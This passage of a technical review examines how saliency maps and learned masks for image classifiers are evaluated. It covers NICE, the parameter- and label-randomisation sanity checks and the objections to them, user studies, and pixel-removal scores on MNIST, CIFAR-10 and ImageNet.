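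The metric ignores everything about the mask except its bounding rectangle. A crisp outline of a cat, a blurred outline and a few specks at the cat's extremities all get the same score if they have the same rectangle, so the metric cannot support a claim about sharp boundaries. It would also be less informative on CIFAR-10, where objects tend to fill the frame, because good masks and many bad ones would have rectangles covering nearly the whole image.

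### The CIFAR-10 pictures

Dabkowski and Gal used a smaller generator for CIFAR-10, with three downsampling blocks instead of five, and trained it from scratch for 20 passes through the data. The classifier was a FitNet, a thin, deep network, with a validation accuracy of 92%. The evidence from this experiment is a figure showing masks for randomly selected validation images.

From these pictures, they conclude that the masks are clearly interpretable, that a person could easily recognise the objects after masking, and that the FitNet learned correct representations of the CIFAR-10 classes. Selecting the images at random was good practice because it prevented them from showing only the most attractive masks. However, whether a person can recognise the object is a matter of plausibility, and pictures alone are not enough to support the conclusion about the FitNet.

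An object-shaped mask would be decent evidence that the FitNet can use the object if the class probability stayed high on the masked image, and stronger evidence if the probability also collapsed when the object was removed. The objective rewards both outcomes, but Dabkowski and Gal don't report how often the trained generator achieved them on CIFAR-10, or the crop metric for that dataset. A generator that has learned to find frogs could produce the same masks for a classifier that depends heavily on the background.

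The ImageNet experiments suggest that the classifier has some influence on the masks. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate generator for each of three classifiers. The masks for AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate, were slightly larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, possibly because AlexNet needs more evidence. The CIFAR-10 experiment used only one classifier, so it could not show this influence.

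### NICE and the L0 penalty

NICE stands for Neural Image Compression and Explanation. Li and Ji wanted one mask to serve two purposes: marking the pixels that matter to a classifier, and deciding which parts of an image to store at high resolution. They attach a gate $z$ to every pixel, with 1 for keep and 0 for drop, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathcal{L}\big(h(x_i \odot z_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_0 \Big)$$

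Here $h$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the true label of image $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The last term is the L0 penalty, which counts the gates that are not exactly zero. Unlike Dabkowski and Gal's average, it counts intermediate values in full. For 100 pixels with a mask value of 0.5, the values add up to 50, but the L0 count is 100. Halving the values would reduce the sum but not the count, so only dropping pixels completely reduces the L0 penalty.

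The number of open gates is hard to minimise by gradient descent because each gate's contribution jumps between 1 and 0. Li and Ji therefore treat each gate as random and learn the probability that it is open. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which has a usable gradient. But computing the expected classification loss would require averaging over every possible mask, and an MNIST image has $2^{784}$ of them.

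They get around this with the hard concrete distribution, an existing technique that replaces the on-off gate with a continuous one. The generator produces a number $\log \alpha$ for each pixel, and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 supplies the noise:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right)(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, s))$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the usual settings of $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, the formula stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off both ends. Everything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1. After training, Li and Ji leave out the noise and compute the mask directly from $\log \alpha$:

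| $\log \alpha$ | Final mask value | Plain sigmoid | Chance of a non-zero gate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The conversion itself makes boundaries sharper. If $\log \alpha$ rises steadily from −2 to 2 across five neighbouring pixels, the largest step between them is 0.38, compared with 0.23 for a plain sigmoid. Three of the five values are intermediate, whereas all five are with the sigmoid.

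Li and Ji add a smoothness term that sums the absolute differences between each pixel and four of its neighbours, two of them diagonal. Unlike the squared penalty, it penalises abrupt and gradual edges equally. They calculate it by replacing each gate with what they call its expected value, but their formula gives the probability that the gate is non-zero, which is the last column of the table. At $\log \alpha = 0$, the true expected value is 0.5, by symmetry, but the formula gives 0.83. The error probably has little practical effect because the term still encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar gates.

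### Raising the penalty on MNIST

On MNIST, Li and Ji explained the predictions of a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that had 99% accuracy. They kept the classifier fixed, switched off the smoothness term and varied the weight of the L0 penalty. At a weight of 1, the masks were almost identical to the digits. At 30, the masks were sparser and, according to Li and Ji, identified the more influential regions. They describe the masks as more concise and coherent than gradient maps or the masks from Dabkowski and Gal's method, and as a good match for how people explain their own decisions.

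These weights must apply to the average over pixels rather than the plain count in the formula. With the count, 150 inked pixels would add 150 to the loss at a weight of 1. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of only 2.3, so an empty mask would give a far lower total loss. With the average over 784 pixels, the same ink adds 0.19 at a weight of 1 and 5.7 at a weight of 30, which fits the masks described.

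One would expect a weak penalty to produce a mask that copies the digit. Dropped pixels are set to the image's average brightness, which is dark grey for a mostly black picture, so dropping the background changes the image only slightly, while dropping the ink erases the digit. The copy is also coherent without a smoothness term because pen strokes are connected. Such a mask could therefore appear even if LeNet did not depend on particular parts of a digit.

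The experiment also shows that researchers can make a learned mask more concise by raising the penalty, until the classifier's loss becomes unacceptable. A comparison of concision between two methods therefore needs to hold something else fixed, such as the classifier's accuracy on the masked images. Otherwise, any difference may only reflect the strength of the penalties.

### The claim about CIFAR-10

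Li and Ji added a CIFAR-10 comparison in a revised version of their paper. They write that NICE's explanations are more concise and that "the boundaries of salient regions are much sharper" than those from gradient maps or from Dabkowski and Gal's method. They think the L0 penalty is the most likely reason. They admit that the images' low resolution makes reliable explanations very challenging.

Li and Ji took the earlier masks directly from Dabkowski and Gal's paper, applied NICE to the same images, and compared the results visually. The choice of images was fair, since Dabkowski and Gal had selected them at random, but the two sets of masks explain different classifiers. The earlier masks explain the FitNet, which has 92% accuracy, while NICE's explain a VGG11, an 11-layer network with 90.8%.

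Two classifiers can have similar accuracy but rely on different parts of an image. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) gives the example of one classifier that uses only the left half of an image and another that uses only the right half. Both could be equally good, but their correct masks would have nothing in common. If the VGG11 relied on smaller features than the FitNet, its masks should be more concise whichever method produced them. The gradient maps don't have this problem because Li and Ji computed them for their own classifier.

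The L0 penalty is a plausible reason for the greater concision, but the sharper boundaries have at least two other possible causes. NICE clips its mask values at both ends, and Dabkowski and Gal's squared penalty penalizes gradual edges less than sharp ones. On ImageNet, their generator also produces masks at a quarter of the image's resolution and enlarges them by interpolation, which softens edges. Dabkowski and Gal don't say whether the CIFAR-10 version does this. Training NICE on the same VGG11 with and without each component would separate these causes.

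### What a small neighbourhood can show

NICE's generator receives the image but no class, so it returns the same mask whether the question is why the picture is a 3 or why it is not an 8. The classifier influences the mask only through training, where the loss compares the classifier's output on the masked image with the true label. How much the mask can reveal about a particular decision then depends on how much of the image the generator uses, and the network sizes in Li and Ji's paper suggest that it uses very little. They don't discuss this, so the analysis below is based on the layers they list.

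The paper describes the MNIST generator as Conv(1,1,3,1,1). The numbers appear to be, in order, input channels, output channels, filter width, stride and padding, and the classifier's listed layers fit this reading. Its first layer, Conv(1,20,5,1,0), would turn a 28-by-28 image into 20 maps of 24 by 24, which pooling halves to 12 by 12. The second, Conv(20,50,5,1,0), would give 50 maps of 8 by 8, halved to 4 by 4. The resulting 800 values match the input size of the next layer.

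Read this way, the MNIST generator is a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels. It has nine weights and usually a bias, so ten numbers produce every mask for every digit. At each pixel,

$$\log \alpha_j = b + \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k x_{j,k}$$

where $x_{j,1}, \dots, x_{j,9}$ are the pixel and its eight neighbours. Two pixels with the same neighbourhood always get the same mask value.

A filter with only nine weights and a bias can produce convincing masks. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and the filter has a weight of 10 on the central pixel, zero on its neighbours and a bias of −5. A black pixel then has $\log \alpha = -5$ and a mask value of 0, while a white pixel has $\log \alpha = 5$ and a mask value of 1. The mask is a copy of the digit with slightly steeper edges, made without a classifier. If all nine weights are 2 and the bias is −16, the filter gives 1 to a pixel in an all-white neighbourhood,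 0.5 if one of the nine pixels is black and 0 if two or more are. This keeps the core of each stroke and drops its edges, so the mask is sparser but still connected and digit-shaped. This second mask resembles what Li and Ji describe at the higher penalty, although their trained filter may have used other weights.

No setting of the filter's ten numbers could show that a classifier depends on the gaps on the left of a handwritten 3. Except for those next to the ink, the pixels in these gaps are surrounded by black, just like the pixels in the corners of the image, so the filter must mark both or neither.

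The CIFAR-10 generator is listed as C(1,1,5,1,0), followed by pooling and enlargement by a factor of two. It is also a single filter, but the entry cannot be correct as printed. A 5-by-5 filter without padding shrinks a 32-by-32 image to 28 by 28, and the later steps return a mask of that size, which doesn't fit the image. The entry also has one input channel, although CIFAR-10 images have three. The obvious correction is a padding of 2, with either three input channels or a conversion to grey, which would give the generator 76 or 26 parameters respectively. Each pooled value would then depend on a 6-by-6 patch, about 3.5% of the image, and would cover a block of four pixels in the mask if enlargement repeats values.

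A patch of this size can contain an edge, a texture or a contrast in brightness. It rarely contains enough to distinguish a cat from a dog, and one filter could not do that anyway. If the CIFAR-10 masks follow the outlines of the objects, it is probably because the objects differ locally from their backgrounds. In that case, the masks resemble the output of an edge or contrast detector. They could look right even if the VGG11 used something else to identify the class.

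The masks still carry some information about the classifier. The filter's weights were trained to suit the VGG11, so they could reflect, for instance, that it usually classifies images well without their smooth areas. That would describe its average behaviour over the dataset, not why it called a particular image a frog. A generator this small also has an advantage over Dabkowski and Gal's because it has little capacity to produce an adversarial pattern for each image or reveal the class through the mask's shape. But the same lack of capacity prevents it from describing individual decisions.

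This limitation matters more when the user cannot compare the mask with a familiar object. *Towards Robust and Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) applied NICE to brain scans to find the regions that matter for identifying schizophrenia. If the generator there also used small neighbourhoods, the marked regions would need an independent check before anyone treated them as the basis of a diagnosis.

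### The removal test on Caltech256

Li and Ji did test faithfulness quantitatively, but on Caltech256, a collection of larger photographs of 256 kinds of objects. The classifier was a ResNet18 with 78.3% accuracy. They replaced a growing share of each test image's pixels with random values and recorded the accuracy. They replaced the pixels with the highest $\log \alpha$ first, the lowest first, or in random order.

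Replacing the pixels that NICE ranked highest reduced accuracy far more than replacing pixels in the other two orders. Li and Ji report only insignificant losses when they replaced the top pixels from gradient maps, Dabkowski and Gal's method, and class activation mapping, which produces coarse heatmaps from a network's last layers. This is real evidence in NICE's favour because they used the whole test set, the same classifier for every method and two sensible controls. The random fill also differs from the constant fill used in training, so the test did not just repeat NICE's training task.

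The Caltech256 generator is larger than the other two but still small, with three 3-by-3 filters, pooling after each, and 48 parameters including biases. Each value it computes depends on a 22-by-22-pixel patch, less than 1% of a 256-by-256 image. The removal test shows that this local information is enough to find pixels the ResNet18 relies on. Removing pixels in a fourth order, by local contrast alone, would have shown whether NICE had learned anything about the ResNet18 beyond its reliance on the detailed parts of a photograph.

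The test also doesn't assess explanations of individual predictions, where Li and Ji infer the most from a mask. In one Caltech256 photograph, the ResNet18 misclassified a hummingbird at a feeder as a bread maker. The mask covered both the bird and the feeder, and they concluded that the combination had caused the error. But the generator never received the class "bread maker", and its training used only true labels. To support their explanation, they would have had to remove the feeder and check whether the probability of "bread maker" fell.

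## Tests of whether a map depends on the classifier

A mask that closely follows an object may get its shape from local contrast instead of the classifier. One way to test this is to change the classifier and see whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo and colleagues did this for several attribution methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format) and ImageNet. They reasoned that if a method gives much the same map for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

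### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues usually did this in a cascade, randomising the output layer first and then one more layer at a time until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the others as trained.

Suppose randomising the weights turns the three-pixel classifier $f = 2a - c$ into $f = -a + b + 0.5c$. On the same image, with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the gradient map changes from $(2, 0, -1)$ to $(-1, 1, 0.5)$, and gradient times input changes from $(2, 0, 0)$ to $(-1, 1, 0)$. Gradient times input is zero at the black pixel $c$ whatever the weights.

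The label test trains a second network on the same images with their labels shuffled, so that a digit's shape is unrelated to its label. A network can still fit such data by memorising it. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to above 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, but it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map is the same for both networks, it cannot explain how a digit's shape relates to its label.

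They compared maps with four measures. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one using the pixels' signed values and the other their absolute values. This correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than MNIST's artificial format. As a check, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures gave values within 0.002 of zero.

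### Which methods passed

On MNIST, Adebayo and colleagues tested a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and a fully connected network with 98.7%. The table below combines results from all their datasets and includes Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
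| Gradient | Changes | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change | Depends on the measure |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat but still marks most of the digit | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

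For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients kept the digit's outline clearly visible, although many pixels' importance values changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones, even though the network had learned no connection between shapes and digits.

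For an X-ray from a competition on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with a trained network and with one whose weights were completely random.

A method can pass the test even if its map still shows some image structure once the weights are random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, points out that the SmoothGrad map in Adebayo and colleagues' cascade turns into a noisy edge detector. SmoothGrad passes because the map changes a lot, but the remaining structure appears without any learning.

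### Why edges appear without learning

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness and needs no classifier or training data. On ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The methods with the most similar maps, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the least sensitive to the paper's tests. Because an edge detector often marks the object, people can easily read its output as an explanation of the predicted class.

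They show where the edges come from with a network of one convolutional layer. It applies a 3-by-3 filter $w$ at every position of the image $x$, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up:

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij})$$

Away from the border, each pixel contributes to nine filter outputs. Pixel $x_{ij}$ contributes to $z_{i+k,\,j+l}$ with weight $w_{kl}$, so changing the pixel slightly changes that output at the rate $w_{kl}$. ReLU lets the change through if the output is positive and blocks it if the output is negative. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 for a unit that lets changes through and 0 for one that blocks them. Adding up the nine contributions gives

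$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a flat region, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units may be active and others inactive, which gives a different sum.

Take a picture with a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, in which every row is the same. Only the column totals of the filter then matter. Let them be 2 for the pixel on the left, 1 for the pixel in the centre and −2 for the pixel on the right. These are eight neighbouring pixels from one row, which continues unchanged on both sides:

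| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Active unit | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

At pixel 2, all three neighbouring units are active, so the gradient is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. Pixel 4 contributes to units 3, 4 and 5, but only unit 3 is active. Pixel 4 is on the right of that unit, so the gradient is −2. The gradient is 1 in the flat regions, whether dark or bright, and differs from 1 only at the four pixels around the edge.

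The weights in this example are arbitrary. This filter would miss an edge from bright to dark, because all its units would stay active there, but a layer normally has many filters and others would detect it. On MNIST's black background, the filter outputs are exactly zero if the layer has no biases. ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, but software uses the same value everywhere, so the gradient is uniform there too.

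The derivation explains why edges can appear in a map from an untrained network, but not why guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed. The two methods are identical in this network because the signal arriving at every ReLU from above is 1, which leaves guided backpropagation no negative signals to remove. They differ only when the network has more layers. A likely reason for the difference is that positive and negative signals cancel irregularly in the ordinary gradient of a deep random network, while guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

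Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conjectured in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines these features. The one-layer derivation supports this for convolutional networks. The fully connected MNIST network has no convolutional filters, so any digit outline in its maps must have another source.

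### How multiplication copies the digit

For gradient times input, the source is the multiplication. It sets the black background to 0, while inside the strokes the pixel value is close to 1 and the product is close to the gradient. The map therefore shows the digit in the colours of the gradient, and random weights change the colours without removing the shape. For a linear model, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same product, $x_i w_i$. (Adebayo and colleagues print half of this, which is a slip.)

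This also explains why their two rank correlations disagree. Suppose two networks have completely unrelated gradients, and the ink covers a share $s$ of the image at uniform brightness. Both maps give zero to the same background pixels, which therefore share the lowest ranks when the signs are removed. The expected rank correlation of the absolute values is

$$\rho = \frac{3(1-s)}{3(1-s) + s^2}$$

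If the ink covers a fifth of the image, the correlation of absolute values is 0.98, even though the gradients are unrelated. Keeping the signs makes the expected correlation zero, because random gradients give inked pixels values above and below the background's equally often. On MNIST, a correlation of absolute values therefore provides almost no information about the classifier unless the background is excluded.

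In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped introduce integrated gradients, objected to the use of absolute values. Integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are kept. They are right that the sign matters, but a viewer who looks mainly at the shape, or sees a display without signs, would still see nearly the same picture from a random network as from a trained one.

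Removing the multiplication is a more direct test of its effect. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) dropped the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ from integrated gradients. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the usual maps kept the structure of the digit, while the maps without the factor looked random. In the weight test on a photograph, dropping the factor nearly halved the SSIM. They recommend looking at both versions, which takes little extra computation and shows how much of a map comes from the image.

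Another repair is to use the scores of all the classes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete, which sets some pixels to zero, and reports that gradient times input then passes the checks. This makes the map depend more on the network, but it doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the ones the network uses.

### Whether the task is to blame

MNIST may be an unfair dataset for comparing maps from trained and random networks. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network has to use it, and even a random network may respond mostly to it. Correct maps for both networks could then look like the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of task confounds the weight test. They argue that a fair test should also include tasks for which a trained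 network needs different parts of the image from those a random network responds to.

They define the effect of the model on the map $M$ of an image $x$ as an average over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( M(x; \text{trained on } t) - M(x; \text{random}) \big) \cdot \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Adebayo and colleagues tested only natural tasks, such as recognising the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks. For one of these, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to classify images as intact or not. On ordinary digits, the guided backpropagation maps from this network clearly differed from those of a random network.

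In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both marked the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. A similar experiment with pairs of small photographs, in which only one picture determined the label, gave the same result. They conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

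The evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, but the reported differences are large, and the experimental design gives a good idea of what a correct map should show. This evidence refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the classifier. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accordingly treats a failed test as a result about a particular combination of method, network and task.

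However, this does little to help someone explain an ordinary MNIST classifier. If the maps for a trained and a random network both show the digit, both may be loosely correct, but neither shows what training changed. A finer explanation should at least show which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8. The same applies to the shuffled-label test, which Yona and Greenfeld did not examine. A network that memorises shuffled labels also has to use the ink, because MNIST images contain nothing else, so an outline of the digit is weak evidence about either network.

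### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, to the weight test itself, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that guided backpropagation did much better in a removal test on ImageNet than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although all three scored better in the weight test. They give two reasons why the weight test can mislead.

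One is that it rewards noise. SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the average values of two patches, $A$ and $B$. The second measures how far their values rise and fall together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C}$$

Here cov is the covariance, var the variance and $C$ a small constant. If both variances are 0.05, $C$ is 0.001 and the patches have a covariance of 0.025, this factor is 0.5. If one patch is random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor falls to 0.01. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score without using the classifier. Gradients of deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from instability.

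The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If a region doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, new top layers can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave it unmarked both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations at least ten times as strong as the other's, and its random contribution is positive, their theorem implies that the weaker group's contribution will match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time.

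Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones. The maps hardly changed, which is appropriate because the network's behaviour had hardly changed either.

This is a strong argument against ranking methods by their similarity scores, and Binder and colleagues advise using the test only to see whether randomisation has any effect. The argument is less convincing as a defence of guided backpropagation. Randomising every weight removes everything the network learned, so a map that still looks the same afterwards can't be showing anything learned. Their removal test also replaced patches with blurred copies. Blurring destroys edges but barely changes flat patches, so the test may favour any map that marks edges. The next section covers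 the removal scores of an edge detector on CIFAR-10, which are relevant to this concern.

### Newer versions of the weight test

Hedström and colleagues (2024), cited in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, proposed two revisions. One averages the maps from several slightly noisy copies of an image before the comparison, which reduces the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are randomized, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. A method that always returns noise doesn't score well on this version, because its maps are just as complex before the weights are randomized as after.

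The result also depends on the order of randomisation, so a single number from this test means little without the procedure that produced it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the Quantus toolkit to shuffle weights from the top down, from the bottom up and in one layer at a time. For one comparison of a bee with a fly, the rank correlation was 0.92 after shuffling the fourth layer alone, but 0.02 at the same stage of the top-down cascade.

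The choice of similarity measure can reverse a test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with built-in explanations. After full randomisation, its maps had a negative rank correlation with the originals, and the most important tenth of the image overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the maps hardly changed. Cosine similarity is high even for different maps when all values are positive and fairly even. For example, the maps $(1, 1, 1.3)$ and $(1.3, 1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although they disagree about the most important pixel.

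Recent papers have kept the test but started to account for these problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. That rank correlation is reasonable for photographs but would be a poor choice for MNIST, for the reason given above. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 and found that its SplitLRP maps barely changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. It treats this result as one diagnostic among several, which is sensible because the convolutional layers kept their learned weights. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), passing both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

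NICE's trained mask generator takes only the image as input, so it returns the same mask even if the classifier changes. A fair weight test would have to train a new generator for the randomised classifier. The test can be more informative for other designs. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its masks became less similar to the originals as the researchers randomised more layers of the classifier.

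### What people learn from maps

Another way to evaluate maps is to test whether they help people understand a classifier. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of evaluation in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*: people's ratings, their performance on a task, and mathematical metrics. The 166 participants in their analysis were graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which hides segments of an image to see which ones affect the prediction. The classifier was a ResNet50 and the pictures came from ImageNet, so the study doesn't directly cover MNIST or CIFAR-10.

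In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of one class with their maps. They estimated how accurately the classifier recognised that class, and then predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. These are the main results:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
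| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the three methods. Grad-CAM led to better accuracy estimates than the other two, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation did best on most metrics, but Kares and colleagues found no advantage for its users, though they had expected one. The differences in performance are small, and the study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped.

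Kares and colleagues also conclude that their two measures of concision contradict each other, but they seem to have read one of them backwards. They treat a low "Sparseness" score as a sign of concision, although "Sparseness" is Quantus's name for the Gini index, which is higher for more concise maps. When it is read correctly, both measures rank guided backpropagation's maps as the most concise and those of Grad-CAM, the method that led to the best accuracy estimates, as the least.

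The correction also changes their comparison of maps within each method. For guided backpropagation and LIME, a higher Gini index was associated with better accuracy estimates. They list this as a surprise, but one would expect it if concise maps are easier to use. For Grad-CAM, higher entropy, which means a less concise map, was associated with better estimates. These results are not strong evidence, because the study had only 12 classes and its statistical models allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. A few easy or difficult classes could have produced the associations.

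An earlier experiment did include people who saw no maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 participants to predict whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. The photographs came from the PASCAL VOC collection, so this study doesn't use MNIST or CIFAR-10 either. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw maps of these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples to a new image.

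People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is barely significant ($p = 0.045$) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Participants in all groups tended to overestimate the network. They predicted that it would be correct in 67.3% of cases, although it was correct on only six of the 14 photographs (42.9%), and they did worse than chance on the photographs it got wrong.

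The maps had a much larger effect on what people talked about. When participants listed features the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of their answers with maps and 54.6% without them concerned parts that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which no set of marked pixels can show. They chose LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred LRP's object contours to LIME's patches. The small gain in prediction suggests that appealing contours don't give people a good understanding of the network.

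The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that saliency maps helped people predict a system's accuracy in two studies, including this one, but not in two others. In a fifth, they helped only when the system was wrong.

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) write in *Poly-CAM*, which introduces a method for making high-resolution maps, that visual assessment "remains the golden standard" for comparing methods. They argue that removing or inserting pixels creates unnatural images, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the marked pixels are exactly the features the network uses. That is a fair criticism of removal tests, but it doesn't make visual assessment more reliable. The bone-age maps would have looked equally good to any judge, although one of the two networks had random weights.

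Looking at maps is more useful for finding possible faults in a classifier. Englebert and colleagues describe a network that was trained to detect broken bones but whose maps highlighted the plaster cast. A person can see at once that this is suspicious, then test the suspicion by covering the cast and rerunning the network.

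## Removing pixels from CIFAR-10 and MNIST images

In removal tests, researchers also cover part of an image and rerun the network, repeating this on thousands of images to score the method that produced the saliency maps. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, these scores depend heavily on the order in which pixels are removed and the value that replaces them, even though the scores look more objective than visual judgements. With some settings, an edge detector gets one of the best scores.

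### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve shows the classifier's output after each removal step. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in that output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

Here $f(x^{(0)})$ is the output for the intact image, $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after $k$ steps, and $L$ is the number of steps. If the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 at the start, then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 after steps 1, 2 and 3, the drops from the starting probability are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. They add up to 1.4, which is divided by 4 because the intact image counts as a point with no drop. This gives an AOPC of 0.35.

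A faithful map should have a high AOPC when removing the most relevant pixels first and a low AOPC when removing the least relevant first.

The deletion and insertion scores use the area under a curve instead. Deletion uses the curve above. Its four outputs average 0.55, which is the starting output of 0.9 minus the AOPC of 0.35, so either score can be calculated from the other if the starting output is known. With the same fill, the insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse, because restoring the 100 most relevant pixels gives the same image as removing all the others.

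### The correlation score

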